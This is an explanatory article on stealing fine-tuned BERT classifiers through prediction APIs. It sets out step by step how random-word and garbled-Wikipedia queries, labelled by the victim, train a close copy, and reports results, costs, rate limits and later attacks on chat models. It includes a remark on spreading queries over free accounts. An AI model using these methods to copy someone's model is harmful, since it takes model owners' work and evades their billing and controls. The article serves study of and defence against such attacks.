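# Extracting fine-tuned BERT classifiers from APIs using the public pretrained model and random queries

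## What is a fine-tuned BERT classifier, and what does it mean to extract one?

A fine-tuned BERT classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Its owner makes it by taking BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, and training it further on labelled examples. Companies often sell access to classifiers through an API, an interface that lets customers send text and get an answer back. Model extraction, or model stealing, means using those answers to build a working copy of the classifier, without access to the classifier's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the owner's labelled examples.

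Anyone can download the pretrained BERT model that the owner fine-tuned, so much of what the attacker wants is already public. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that an attacker who starts from the same model can train a close copy even when the queries are random words. The main open question about such attacks is how many fewer queries the attacker needs because of the shared starting point, and how much of that reduction remains when the attacker and owner start from different models.

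### The encoder and the head

BERT is an encoder, a model that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or word fragment. Each vector depends on the whole text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia, mainly by having it fill in blanks. They picked 15% of the word fragments at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the weights so that the model got better at predicting the originals from the words on both sides. If the last word of "my dog is hairy" is hidden, the right answer is "hairy", so nobody has to label anything. A second exercise was to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. The two sizes are BERT-base, with 110 million parameters and vectors of length H = 768, and BERT-large, with 340 million parameters and H = 1,024.

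None of this yields a sentiment classifier yet. To get one, the owner adds a head, a small layer that turns the encoder's output into scores for the possible answers. BERT puts a special marker in front of every input, and the vector at that marker's position serves as the embedding of the whole text. For K possible answers the head is a table of K × H weights. Multiplying the embedding by this table gives K scores, and the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum) turns the scores into probabilities. The whole classifier is then a composition of two functions:

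g(x) = head(encoder(x))

The head starts with random weights and the encoder starts with the downloaded ones. The owner then fine-tunes the model by training both parts together on labelled data, in small steps.

The two parts differ enormously in size. A two-way classifier on BERT-base has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights in its head, against 110 million parameters in the encoder. So when fine-tuning begins, an outsider knows all but roughly one in 70,000 of the model's parameters. When it ends, the outsider can no longer count on any of them being exactly right, since training has moved the encoder too. Both parts are now private, and what the outsider still has is the place the encoder set out from. That is worth a good deal: pretraining BERT-large took Devlin and colleagues four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, while they put fine-tuning at an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU. (Some owners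 leave the encoder frozen, exactly as published, and train only the head. The head is then the only secret, and an attacker may be able to solve for its weights with algebra.)

### What the attacker sees

The classifier behind the API is the victim model, and the attacker's copy is the extracted model. The attacker can send any text and read the reply, but cannot see the victim model's internals. APIs differ in how much they return. A hard label is only the winning class, such as "positive". A soft label is the full set of probabilities, such as 0.93 positive and 0.07 negative. A question-answering service may return an answer span, which is a stretch of words from a passage the user supplied. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists finer levels of detail, from the label alone to the raw scores before softmax. Detailed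 replies used to be normal. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML, and found that all four returned high-precision confidence values along with the label.

The attacker has neither the victim's weights nor its training data. In the attack of Krishna and colleagues, the attacker knows the task, the input format and the possible answers, and correctly guesses that the victim was fine-tuned from BERT. The attacker writes queries x₁, …, xₘ, collects the victim's replies g(x₁), …, g(xₘ), and trains a new model g′ on the pairs. Some attackers want to use the service without paying for it. Others want a copy to experiment on, for instance to find inputs that will fool the original or to learn about the private training data.

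Training one model on another's outputs is also a common engineering technique called distillation. Krishna and Papernot, in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, name three ways extraction differs from it. An extractor usually lacks the victim's training data or anything much like it, which someone distilling a model usually has. The extractor may also get only a label, while the distiller gets the full probabilities and sometimes the model's inner layers. Finally, the distiller wants a smaller model, but the extractor mainly wants one that performs as well as the victim, whatever its size. The training step is much the same in both cases, so the two differ in access and purpose. That distinction has since become less clear. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, keep the same definition of extraction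 for today's chat models (query access, a limited number of queries, a substitute trained on the replies) but count distillation through an API as one of the attacks.

### An accurate copy, a matching copy, or the weights

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "a good copy". The first is accuracy, which is how often the copy gives the correct answer on real test data. The second is agreement (they call it fidelity), which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. The third is recovery of the victim's weights, or at least of a set of weights that gives identical outputs on every possible input.

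A copy can be as accurate as the victim and still often disagree with it. Suppose a victim labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets only the last 20 wrong. A copy that gets only the first 20 wrong has the same accuracy, 80%, but gives the same answers as the victim only on reviews 21 to 80, so their agreement is 60%. A second copy that gets only the last 20 wrong also has an accuracy of 80%, but agrees with the victim on all 100. The second copy is no more useful to someone who just wants free sentiment analysis, and a copy that corrected the victim's mistakes would be better still, but someone looking for inputs that fool the victim needs a copy that makes the same mistakes.

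Recovering the exact weights of a network like BERT from its answers alone is impossible. Reordering the units inside a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every output the same, so no set of queries can tell the two versions apart. At best, an attacker can recover a network that behaves identically. Jagielski and colleagues did this by direct calculation for networks with one hidden layer, using raw scores at 64-bit precision. BERT-base has 12 layers, each more complicated than one of those networks.

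Learning-based attacks, which train a copy on the victim's answers, have trouble even with agreement. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the training set and settings of a victim that classified clothing images. The copy still agreed with the victim on only about 93.4% of test images, because the initial weights and the order of examples were random. Fixing both raised agreement only to 93.7%. On images of pure noise, agreement was about 60%. Agreement can be higher on easier tasks. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports almost 99% on handwritten digits.

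More recently, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted a BERT classifier of financial sentiment with two standard attacks, and the copies agreed with the victim on roughly 92% to 94% of inputs. They then made hundreds of slight variants of each copy by applying dropout, which switches off a small random share of a network's signals. With dropout rates of 1% to 3%, at least one variant gave a different label from the copy on 14% to 32% of inputs. This measure is strict because an input counts if even one variant in 500 differs, and any single variant may differ from the copy far less often. Still, the answers to the queries evidently did not determine the label for a fair number of inputs.

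### Four tasks and their scores

Krishna and colleagues tried their attack on four standard tasks, with BERT-large as the victim's base model.

| Task | Input | Answer | Training examples | Weights in a BERT-large head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | one sentence | positive or negative | 67,349 | 2,048 |
| MNLI | two sentences | entailment, contradiction or neutral | 392,702 | 3,072 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | passage and question | a span of the passage | 87,599 | 2,048 |
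| BoolQ | passage and question | yes or no | 9,427 | 2,048 |

The attacker's query budget is given as a multiple of the victim's training set size. A budget of "1x" means that the attacker sends as many queries as the victim had training examples, which is far more for MNLI than for BoolQ.

SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews. A classifier should label "The jokes land and the cast is superb" as positive. In MNLI, the classifier must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the sentence "A man is making music" follows (entailment), "The stage is empty" cannot be true (contradiction), and "The man is famous" might or might not be true (neutral).

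SQuAD 1.1 (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, *SQuAD*, 2016) pairs questions with Wikipedia passages that contain the answer. For example, one passage describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity"; the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". For this task, the head instead consists of two vectors of length H, one that scores each position in the passage as the start of the answer and one that scores it as the end. The highest-scoring pair of start and end positions gives the answer.

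BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" In the accompanying passage, the team reached the finals once and lost, so the reader has to infer that the answer is no. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are yes, so a program that always answers yes is right about 62% of the time, and a copy with 66% accuracy has learned very little. Human annotators reach 90%.

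For SST-2, MNLI and BoolQ, accuracy is simply the share of correct answers. Spans need something finer, since an answer can be partly right. Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the predicted span equals one of the reference answers word for word, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlap. Take precision, the share of predicted words that are in the reference answer, and recall, the share of reference words that are in the prediction; then

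F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case where one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the shorter answer is the reference, the longer one has four words after dropping the article, and two of them match, so precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. F1 is about 0.67, while exact match is 0. The score for a test set is the average over its questions, using the best match when a question has several reference answers. People score 86.8 F1 and 77.0 exact match on SQuAD, falling short of 100 mostly because of such harmless differences in wording. Krishna and colleagues measure agreement on SQuAD with the same two formulas, using the victim's span as the reference.

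### Extraction before BERT

Random queries worked very well on the first, simple targets. Tramèr and colleagues attacked logistic regression, a model that multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant β, and squeezes the sum into a probability p. Undoing the squeeze gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β

which is a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are normally enough to solve for the model outright. On Amazon's service, against models they had trained in their own accounts, they needed 650 queries for one model and 1,485 for another, and the copies matched on every input they tested. A different method, which traces the paths of a decision tree, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries on BigML. When the service returned only labels, attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

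Deep image classifiers have no such easy equations, so attackers trained copies instead, and mostly wanted real pictures for this. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the Knockoff Nets attack, which sends the victim ordinary photographs from the public ImageNet collection and builds the copy on a public pretrained network, without knowing the victim's data or architecture. When Pal and colleagues instead sent 100,000 noise images to a classifier with ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), their copy agreed with it on 10.6% of test images, about what guessing would give. With 100,000 natural images, agreement was 81.57%. The victim had labelled a large share of the noise "frog", so the attacker had hardly any examples of some other classes.

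Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, found a partial exception. They knew the victim's architecture, received soft labels, and sent 600,000 images of random black and white pixels, varying the share of white pixels from batch to batch. Their copy of a handwritten-digit classifier reached 95.93% accuracy, against 99.03% for the victim. The same method failed on notMNIST, a dataset of letters in many typefaces, where the copy reached 10.47% and the victim 88.62%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of noise. In a smaller test on the digits, the copy reached 11.72% with pixels drawn uniformly between black and white, and 98.02% with noise in which neighbouring pixels tend to match.

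Random text had also worked poorly in earlier extractions. Pal and colleagues extracted small text classifiers too, including one that gave IMDB film reviews one of two possible labels. A copy trained on 100,000 random-word queries agreed with this victim 53.23% of the time, compared with 86.38% for a copy trained on 89,000 queries of real Wikipedia text. However, their victims were networks with a single convolutional layer and shared no large public encoder with the copies.

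## How does an attacker copy the classifier with random words?

The attack of Krishna and colleagues has five steps:

1. Write m queries x₁, …, xₘ by sampling words.
2. Send each query to the API.
3. Store each query with its reply. This gives a training set {(xᵢ, g(xᵢ))}, i = 1, …, m, where g is the victim model.
4. Download the public BERT, add a new head with random weights, and fine-tune both parts on the stored pairs.
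5. Test the resulting copy, g′, on real examples of the task.

Step 4 repeats what the owner did to make the victim, except that the attacker uses nonsense labeled by the victim instead of real sentences labeled by people.

No query depends on an earlier reply, so the attacker can write all of them before sending any. Attacks on image classifiers are often adaptive, using earlier replies to look for inputs near the boundary between two classes. That is harder with text because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. Krishna and colleagues tried an adaptive version using HotFlip, a method for finding small edits that change a text classifier's output, but had limited success.

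### Where the words come from

The two query generators, RANDOM and WIKI, both use WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. For SST-2, the film-review task, RANDOM keeps only the 10,000 most common words in the collection. It gives each query the length of a real WikiText-103 sentence and draws each word uniformly from this list, so "the" is as likely to appear as the 10,000th word. The queries therefore rarely contain connecting words such as "of" and "and", which make up much of normal English, but often contain names, years and words with a comma or full stop attached. For example, the victim model labelled the query "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society" positive with 99.45% probability.

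WIKI starts from a real sentence. For SST-2, it replaces every word outside the 10,000 most common with a random word from that list, so many of these sentences are also garbled, such as "So many were produced that thousands were Brown's by coin 1973" (98.59% positive).

For the passages in SQuAD and BoolQ, RANDOM picks a length from real paragraph lengths and draws words from the full vocabulary in proportion to their frequency. "The" and "of" then appear about as often as they do in Wikipedia, though in no sensible order. WIKI simply takes a real paragraph. (Krishna and Papernot, in their blog post, mention only sampling by frequency, but the paper uses uniform sampling for SST-2 and MNLI.)

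### Inputs that come in pairs

In MNLI, SQuAD and BoolQ, the right answer depends on how two texts relate. Krishna and colleagues found that the generators alone were not enough for these tasks, so they added rules that build the second text from the first.

In real MNLI data, the first sentence (the premise) and the second (the hypothesis) often share many words. The attacker therefore generates a premise in the same way as an SST-2 query, then makes the hypothesis by copying the premise and replacing a word three times, each time choosing a random position and a random word from the 10,000. The same position can be chosen more than once, which happens about a third of the time for an eight-word premise. Two of the example pairs in the paper differ in only two words.

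It does not seem to matter much whether the attacker generates the premise or the hypothesis first. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, generated the hypothesis first and swapped three of its words to get the premise. They also drew words uniformly from the WikiText-103 vocabulary and used only hard labels, and their attack still worked.

Questions in SQuAD tend to reuse words from the passage. To write a query question, the attacker draws 5 to 15 words at random from the paragraph, puts an opening word in front and adds a question mark. The 22 possible opening words include "What", "Who" and "Why", but also "According", "During" and "The". This rule produced the question "For The proximity to the from untenable more?" from a real paragraph about an evacuation in the First World War, and the victim's answer was "Ottoman forces".

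BoolQ questions follow the same rule, but they start with words such as "is", "can" and "did" and have no question mark, since real BoolQ questions have none.

### Turning the answers into a loss

Fine-tuning needs a loss, a number that measures how far the copy's outputs are from the victim's replies. Training adjusts the weights to make it smaller. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. If the API returns soft labels over K possible answers, the loss is

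L_soft = −(1/m) Σᵢ Σₖ gₖ(xᵢ) ln g′ₖ(xᵢ)

Here gₖ(xᵢ) is the victim's probability for answer k on query i, and g′ₖ(xᵢ) is the copy's. If the API returns only the winning answer yᵢ, the attacker treats that answer as having probability 1 and the others 0. As *Self-Knowledge Distillation in Natural Language Processing* (2019) shows for a single example, all but one of the terms in the inner sum then vanish, which leaves

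L_hard = −(1/m) Σᵢ ln g′_yᵢ(xᵢ)

L_soft is smallest when the copy outputs exactly the same probabilities as the victim, whereas L_hard keeps falling as the copy's probability for the victim's top answer approaches 1, even if the victim gave that answer a probability of only 0.6. In practice, the attacker loses little accuracy by using hard labels.

Distillation also uses the soft loss, but *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) recommends adding a second term that rewards predicting the correct labels, if these are available. An attacker who sends random words cannot use this second term, because a meaningless sentence has no correct label.

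For SQuAD, the attacker finds the positions s and e where the victim's answer starts and ends in the paragraph. Following the training objective of Devlin and colleagues, the loss for one query is

−ln P_start(s) − ln P_end(e)

where P_start and P_end are the softmaxes of the copy's start and end scores. This is the hard-label loss applied twice, with positions in the paragraph as the classes.

### One MNLI query from start to finish

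Suppose the RANDOM generator picks a length of eight and draws these words as the premise:

> river seven Martin typically beneath album officers green

The three replacements happen to fall on "Martin", "album" and "green", and the new words are "railway", "Senate" and "twice". The hypothesis is then:

> river seven railway typically beneath Senate officers twice

A person couldn't tell whether the second line follows from the first, but the victim still returns an answer because its softmax always produces three probabilities that add up to 1. BERT takes the pair as a single sequence with a separator between the two texts, so the embedding can depend on both. The victim might return 0.02 for entailment, 0.90 for contradiction and 0.08 for neutral. The attacker stores the two lines with these probabilities as one training example. A query budget of 1x gives the attacker 392,702 examples.

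The copy starts with a random head, so its first probabilities for this pair mean nothing. Suppose they are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, in the same order. The soft loss on this example is

−(0.02 ln 0.35 + 0.90 ln 0.25 + 0.08 ln 0.40) ≈ 1.34

To reduce the loss, the training program calculates how it changes with each of the three scores that go into the softmax. For cross-entropy, this slope is the copy's probability minus the victim's, which gives 0.33 for entailment, −0.65 for contradiction and 0.32 for neutral. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its slope, so the contradiction score goes up and the other two go down. The program then works backwards through the network to find how each weight in the head and encoder contributed to the scores, and changes all the weights slightly.

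If the copy later gives 0.03, 0.88 and 0.09 for the pair, the loss is about 0.378. The lowest possible loss is 0.375, which the copy would reach by matching the victim's probabilities exactly. With a hard label, the attacker would have stored only the word "contradiction". The loss would have fallen from −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 to −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13, and further training would push the copy's probability of contradiction past the victim's 0.90 towards 1.

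Krishna and colleagues trained their standard MNLI and SQuAD copies for three passes over the stored pairs, the same number Devlin and colleagues used to fine-tune BERT on the real data. At Devlin and colleagues' batch size of 32, three passes over 392,702 pairs take about 36,800 weight updates.

### Testing the copy on real text

The copy has so far seen no real examples of the task, though it may have seen some Wikipedia text. Krishna and colleagues tested it on each task's development set, which contains real labelled examples that the dataset's makers keep separate from the training data. For the classification tasks, they computed accuracy and agreement from each model's top answer, not its probabilities.

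An attacker outside the laboratory may have no such test set. They would have to label some real examples by hand to estimate accuracy. Estimating agreement requires only unlabelled text and one more query for each test input.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must know enough about the task to write usable queries. SST-2 requires very little knowledge because any string of words is a valid input. For the paired tasks, the attacker must also know that a hypothesis tends to repeat words from the premise and that a question tends to repeat words from the passage. The output format determines the shape of the copy's head. The attacker also needs a suitable base model, which in the main experiments is the same BERT-large that the victim started from.

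The attacker does not know the victim's training examples or the distribution they came from. Some attacks assume the attacker knows even less. For example, the Knockoff Nets attacker in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* does not know what the API is for or what its classes mean, although it always receives the full set of probabilities.

The attacker in Krishna and colleagues' experiments is better informed than this list suggests in two respects. First, they chose between uniform and frequency-based sampling by seeing which extracted best, and they compared several versions of the SQuAD and MNLI generators by the copies' scores on real development data. An attacker with no labelled examples could not have made these comparisons, but can now read the results in their paper. Second, SQuAD's passages and WikiText-103 both come from Wikipedia, so the attacker draws on the same source as the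 victim, though without having the victim's passages. SST-2 is a fairer test in this respect because its sentences come from film reviews. The choice of word list can matter a great deal. When Keskar and colleagues took their random words from papers about COVID-19, their MNLI copy did no better than chance.

### Later attacks with other queries

Later work on BERT classifiers has mostly kept the training step and changed the queries. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the public BERT on the victim's soft labels, but queried the victim with real Amazon reviews or news articles. To choose such text, the attacker has to guess the victim's subject area, and the copies were usually more accurate when the guess was close.

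Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) report in *MeaeQ* that random-word queries did not work well in their tests. Their main experiments used much smaller query budgets, between 120 and 960 queries. They also found that randomly chosen queries could produce labels as lopsided as 30 to 1 on a hate-speech classifier, which leaves few examples of the rarer class.

Researchers searched WikiText-103 for sentences related to the task. To attack a film-review classifier, they used a public model trained on MNLI, with each Wikipedia sentence as the premise and "This is a movie review" as the hypothesis. They kept the sentences for which the probability of entailment was at least 0.95. They then grouped these into one cluster per available query and sent the API the sentence closest to the centre of each cluster.

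The same scheme applies to chat models, which reply with text instead of a class. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) benchmarks current attacks, three of which still use plain fine-tuning on the victim's replies. One of the three, QEDKS, chooses its queries adaptively, though. When limited to 1,000 queries, it starts with three seed queries, uses templates to expand them into 498 more, and then asks 499 follow-up questions about the answers.

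## How good are the copies, and what do they cost?

Krishna and colleagues first ran their attack at a budget of 1x, with one query for each of the victim's training examples. The table shows accuracy on the development set (F1 for SQuAD) and, in brackets, the copy's agreement with the victim on the same real examples. The prices are estimates and cover only the queries.

| Task | Queries | Price | Victim | RANDOM copy | WIKI copy | WIKI copy, hard labels |
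|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 (92.8) | 91.4 (94.9) | 91.3 (94.2) |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 (80.4) | 77.8 (82.2) | 77.1 (80.9) |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 (78.1) | 86.1 (86.6) | – |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | failed | 66.8 (72.5) | 66.0 (73.0) |
| BoolQ at 50x | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | – | 72.7 (84.7) | – |

On SST-2, a copy trained on strings of random words was only three points less accurate than the victim, and a copy trained on garbled Wikipedia sentences was within two points. On SQuAD, the WIKI copy kept 95% of the victim's F1, although every question in its training data was a jumble of words from the paragraph. Exact match fell further, from 83.9 for the victim to 77.1 for the WIKI copy and 68.5 for the RANDOM copy.

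In their abstract, Krishna and colleagues call an extracted model "only slightly worse" than its victim. That is fair for SST-2 but generous for MNLI, where the copies trail by 8 to 9.5 points. The WIKI copy gets 22.2% of the MNLI pairs wrong, compared with 14.2% for the victim, which is about 56% more mistakes.

The copies did worst on BoolQ. The victim beat a program that always answers yes by 14 points, while the WIKI copy at 1x beat it by less than five. Training on RANDOM queries did not work at all. BoolQ is by far the smallest dataset, so 1x means relatively few queries. With 50 times as many, the WIKI copy recovered about three quarters of the victim's lead over the always-yes program.

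### Labels without probabilities

For the three classification tasks, the attacker normally received soft labels. Krishna and colleagues repeated the WIKI attacks with hard labels, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points on SST-2, 0.7 on MNLI and 0.8 on BoolQ. Agreement fell slightly on SST-2 and MNLI and rose slightly on BoolQ. An owner who hides the probabilities therefore gets almost no protection from this attack. (On SQuAD the attacker only ever received an answer span.)

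One likely reason is that the victim often assigns nearly all the probability to one label. For example, it gave one of the WIKI pairs in the paper a 99.90% probability of entailment, and that soft label carries hardly any more information than the word "entailment".

Krishna and colleagues did not repeat the RANDOM attacks with hard labels, and probabilities could matter more in those attacks. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) found that soft labels help most when the queries look very unlike real data and the attacker has few real examples. In its most striking case, from image classification, an attacker with 1% of the victim's training images, plus images of random noise, reached 26.43% accuracy with hard labels and 47.24% with soft ones. The benefit was weaker on MNLI than on images.

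### Where extra queries stop helping

Krishna and colleagues then varied the number of queries from a tenth of the training set size to ten times that size. The columns marked "real" give the score of BERT-large after ordinary fine-tuning on that share of the original training set with the correct labels.

| Budget | SST-2 real | SST-2 RANDOM | SST-2 WIKI | MNLI real | MNLI RANDOM | MNLI WIKI | SQuAD real | SQuAD RANDOM | SQuAD WIKI | BoolQ real | BoolQ WIKI |
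|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | 90.4 | 75.9 | 89.6 | 81.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 | 84.1 | 60.6 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| 0.2x | 92.1 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 86.6 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| 0.5x | 92.5 | 89.0 | 91.7 | 85.1 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 83.8 | 69.9 | 64.7 |
| 1x | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 76.1 | 66.8 |
| 2x | – | 90.5 | 91.6 | – | 77.5 | 78.9 | – | 81.9 | 87.4 | – | 67.6 |
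| 5x | – | 90.4 | 91.2 | – | 78.5 | 79.7 | – | 84.8 | 88.4 | – | 69.8 |
| 10x | – | 90.1 | 91.4 | – | 77.6 | 79.3 | – | 85.8 | 89.4 | – | 70.3 |

On SST-2, WIKI queries need only a small budget to come close to their best score. A copy trained on about 6,700 of them scores 89.6%, and from 0.2x onwards the score varies by about one point. That is about nine of the development set's 872 sentences, so this variation means little. RANDOM queries need a somewhat larger budget. Doubling it from 0.1x to 0.2x adds almost 12 points, and the score barely changes after 1x.

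On MNLI, the copies' accuracy levels off further below the victim's. Both kinds of query bring most of their gains by 0.5x, and going from 1x to 5x adds only about two points. Even at 10x, or nearly four million queries, the WIKI copy is still more than six points below the victim, so a shortage of queries can't explain the gap.

SQuAD copies keep improving as the query budget grows. Between 1x and 10x, the RANDOM copy gains almost seven points, and the WIKI copy ends 1.2 points below the victim. Real paragraphs help a lot on this task, where the attacker needs about ten times as many RANDOM queries as WIKI queries to reach 86 F1. BoolQ copies improve slowly and were still improving at 50x.

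Krishna and Papernot regard these results as lower bounds, since a cleverer attacker could use earlier answers to decide what to ask next.

### Does the copy replicate the victim?

Krishna and Papernot describe the attacker's aim as a model that replicates the victim's performance, and the copies come close on SST-2 and SQuAD. Agreement measures how closely a copy's outputs match the victim's, mistakes included. In most cases it is only slightly higher than accuracy.

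When a task has only two possible answers, we can work out how many mistakes the victim and the copy share. On SST-2, the victim gets about 60 of the 872 sentences wrong and the WIKI copy about 75, for a total of 135 mistakes. They disagree on about 45 sentences, and exactly one of them is wrong each time. The other 90 mistakes must come from 45 sentences that both models get wrong, so the copy repeats about three quarters of the victim's mistakes. It may not have learned all of these from the victim, because some sentences are hard and a separately trained model would get many of them wrong too. On BoolQ, the same calculation gives 62% at 1x and 75% at 50x, so the copy also matches the victim's mistakes more closely with a larger query budget.

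The SQuAD copies agree with the victim much less on meaningless text than on real questions. Krishna and colleagues tested them on new queries from the generators that had produced their training data. Although each copy had trained on 87,599 such queries, agreement was only 59.2 F1 for the WIKI copy and 50.5 F1 for the RANDOM copy. On real SQuAD questions, which neither copy had seen in training, agreement was 86.6 and 78.1 F1. They conclude that copy and victim are far from being the same function.

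Part of this is due to the queries. Krishna and colleagues also trained the SQuAD victim five times on the same real data, changing only the random seed. On average, two of these models agreed at 90.4 F1 on the development set, but at only 53.0 on WIKI queries and 41.2 on RANDOM queries. So a copy matches its victim slightly better than a retrained victim would on meaningless text, while the WIKI copy matches it slightly worse on real questions. Overall, the WIKI copy is about as close to the victim as the owner would get by training the model again. That is close enough for someone who wants free answers to ordinary questions, but it is a weak basis for predicting how the victim will respond to strange inputs.

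### Where the prices come from

Google sold a sentiment-analysis service but had no public service for MNLI-style inference or question answering. Krishna and colleagues therefore assumed that any query would cost the same as one for sentiment or entity analysis. They reasoned that every victim model is BERT-large plus a single layer, so inputs of equal length need about the same computation.

Google bills in units of 1,000 characters, rounding up, and the first 5,000 units each month are free. The price for SST-2 is then

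(67,349 − 5,000) × $0.001 = $62.35

SQuAD costs more per query because many of its paragraphs run past 1,000 characters and count as two or more units. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* still listed sentiment analysis at $1 per thousand units after the free allowance, and 50 cents per thousand beyond the first million units in a month.

At these rates, small attacks cost little. The WIKI attack on SST-2 at 0.1x, which gave 89.6% accuracy, would cost $1.73. Krishna and colleagues estimated that their most expensive attack cost around $500, but that excludes the 10x budgets, and MNLI at 10x would cost about $2,460. Most of that money would be wasted, since the WIKI copy was only 1.5 points better at 10x than at 1x.

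All of these prices are rough. Krishna and colleagues calculated them from the lengths of the original training examples, but the attacker's queries may be longer or shorter. Another provider could charge far more or less for the same computation. An attacker might also pay nothing, by spreading the queries over many accounts with free allowances or by scraping a website that uses the model. The prices also leave out the cost of training the copy and the attacker's time.

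The attack costs little but needs a very large number of queries. Google Cloud limits customers of this service to 600 requests a minute and 800,000 a day. Under those limits, the 392,702 queries for MNLI would take 11 hours without a break, and the 10x run would take about five days.

### What the attack saves

If the attacker had real labelled examples instead, training on a tenth of the SST-2 training set (about 6,700 sentences) would give 90.4%, slightly more than 67,349 random queries do. A tenth of the MNLI training set gives 81.9%, which is better than any extracted model. The attack does better on SQuAD, where training on 87,599 WIKI queries works nearly as well as training on a fifth of the real data, and ten times as many queries work slightly better than half of the real data.

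Shafran and colleagues express the trade-off as an inequality. Extraction is worth the money if

nₐ(pₐ + cₐ) < n(p + c)

where n is the number of examples needed without the attack, p is the price of a label, c is the cost of collecting an example, and the subscript a marks the same quantities for the attacker. Random words cost nothing to collect, so cₐ is zero. Putting in the SST-2 figures, with $62.35 on the left and n = 6,735 on the right, the attack saves money if a real labelled sentence costs more than about 0.9 cents.

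Human labels usually cost more than that. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers about 8.3 cents per label to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. At that rate, 6,735 labels would cost about $560, nine times as much as the random queries. Labeling a tenth of MNLI would cost about $3,260, compared with $388 for the attack, though training on it would also give a better model.

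However, someone who only wants a good sentiment classifier now needs far fewer labels. In *Training with ML-labeled Data via Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), a classifier trained on 256 labelled examples reached 92.78% on the same 872 SST-2 sentences, more than any of the extracted models. At 8.3 cents each, those labels would cost about $21. Part of this accuracy comes from the base model, RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT of about the same size, which an attacker can also download. With 128 labels, ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.95% in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), about the same as the copy trained on 67,349 random queries.

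General-purpose language models have made labels cheaper still. Hakimi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label the same kind of comments for about 0.1 cents each, which is what Google charges for one sentiment query. They then fine-tuned four BERT-type encoders on GPT-5.2 labels and on human labels. With 3,800 labels from either source, three encoders scored almost the same, and the fourth did better with the GPT-5.2 labels. Three of the four encoders did better with 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, than with 3,800 human labels, which cost $316.

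In that experiment, GPT-5.2 answered two questions about each comment: whether it was about immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. At 3,800 labels, using a single overall question lowered F1 by roughly two to five points. The classifiers trained on machine labels tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, spent even less. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a model with downloadable weights, to label 11,451 tweets as relevant or irrelevant to analysts who track cyber threats. By their figures, this works out at about 45 cents in total. Encoders trained on these labels reached about 98% of the F1 of encoders trained on 1,497 human labels. With equal numbers of labels, the human ones gave F1 scores about three points higher.

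So if a general-purpose model can already do a task, an attacker with some real text has little reason to query the victim. Shafran and colleagues reached a similar view when labels were more expensive. They gave an attacker a share of the real MNLI inputs without the labels, and had a BERT-base victim with 83.64% accuracy label them. Training on a tenth of the inputs produced a copy with 77.85% accuracy, and training on half produced one with 81.94%. The copies did about equally well with the victim's soft labels, its hard labels or the original correct labels, and did not learn any faster from the victim's. They conclude that the victim is only a source of labels, and that other sources are sometimes cheaper.

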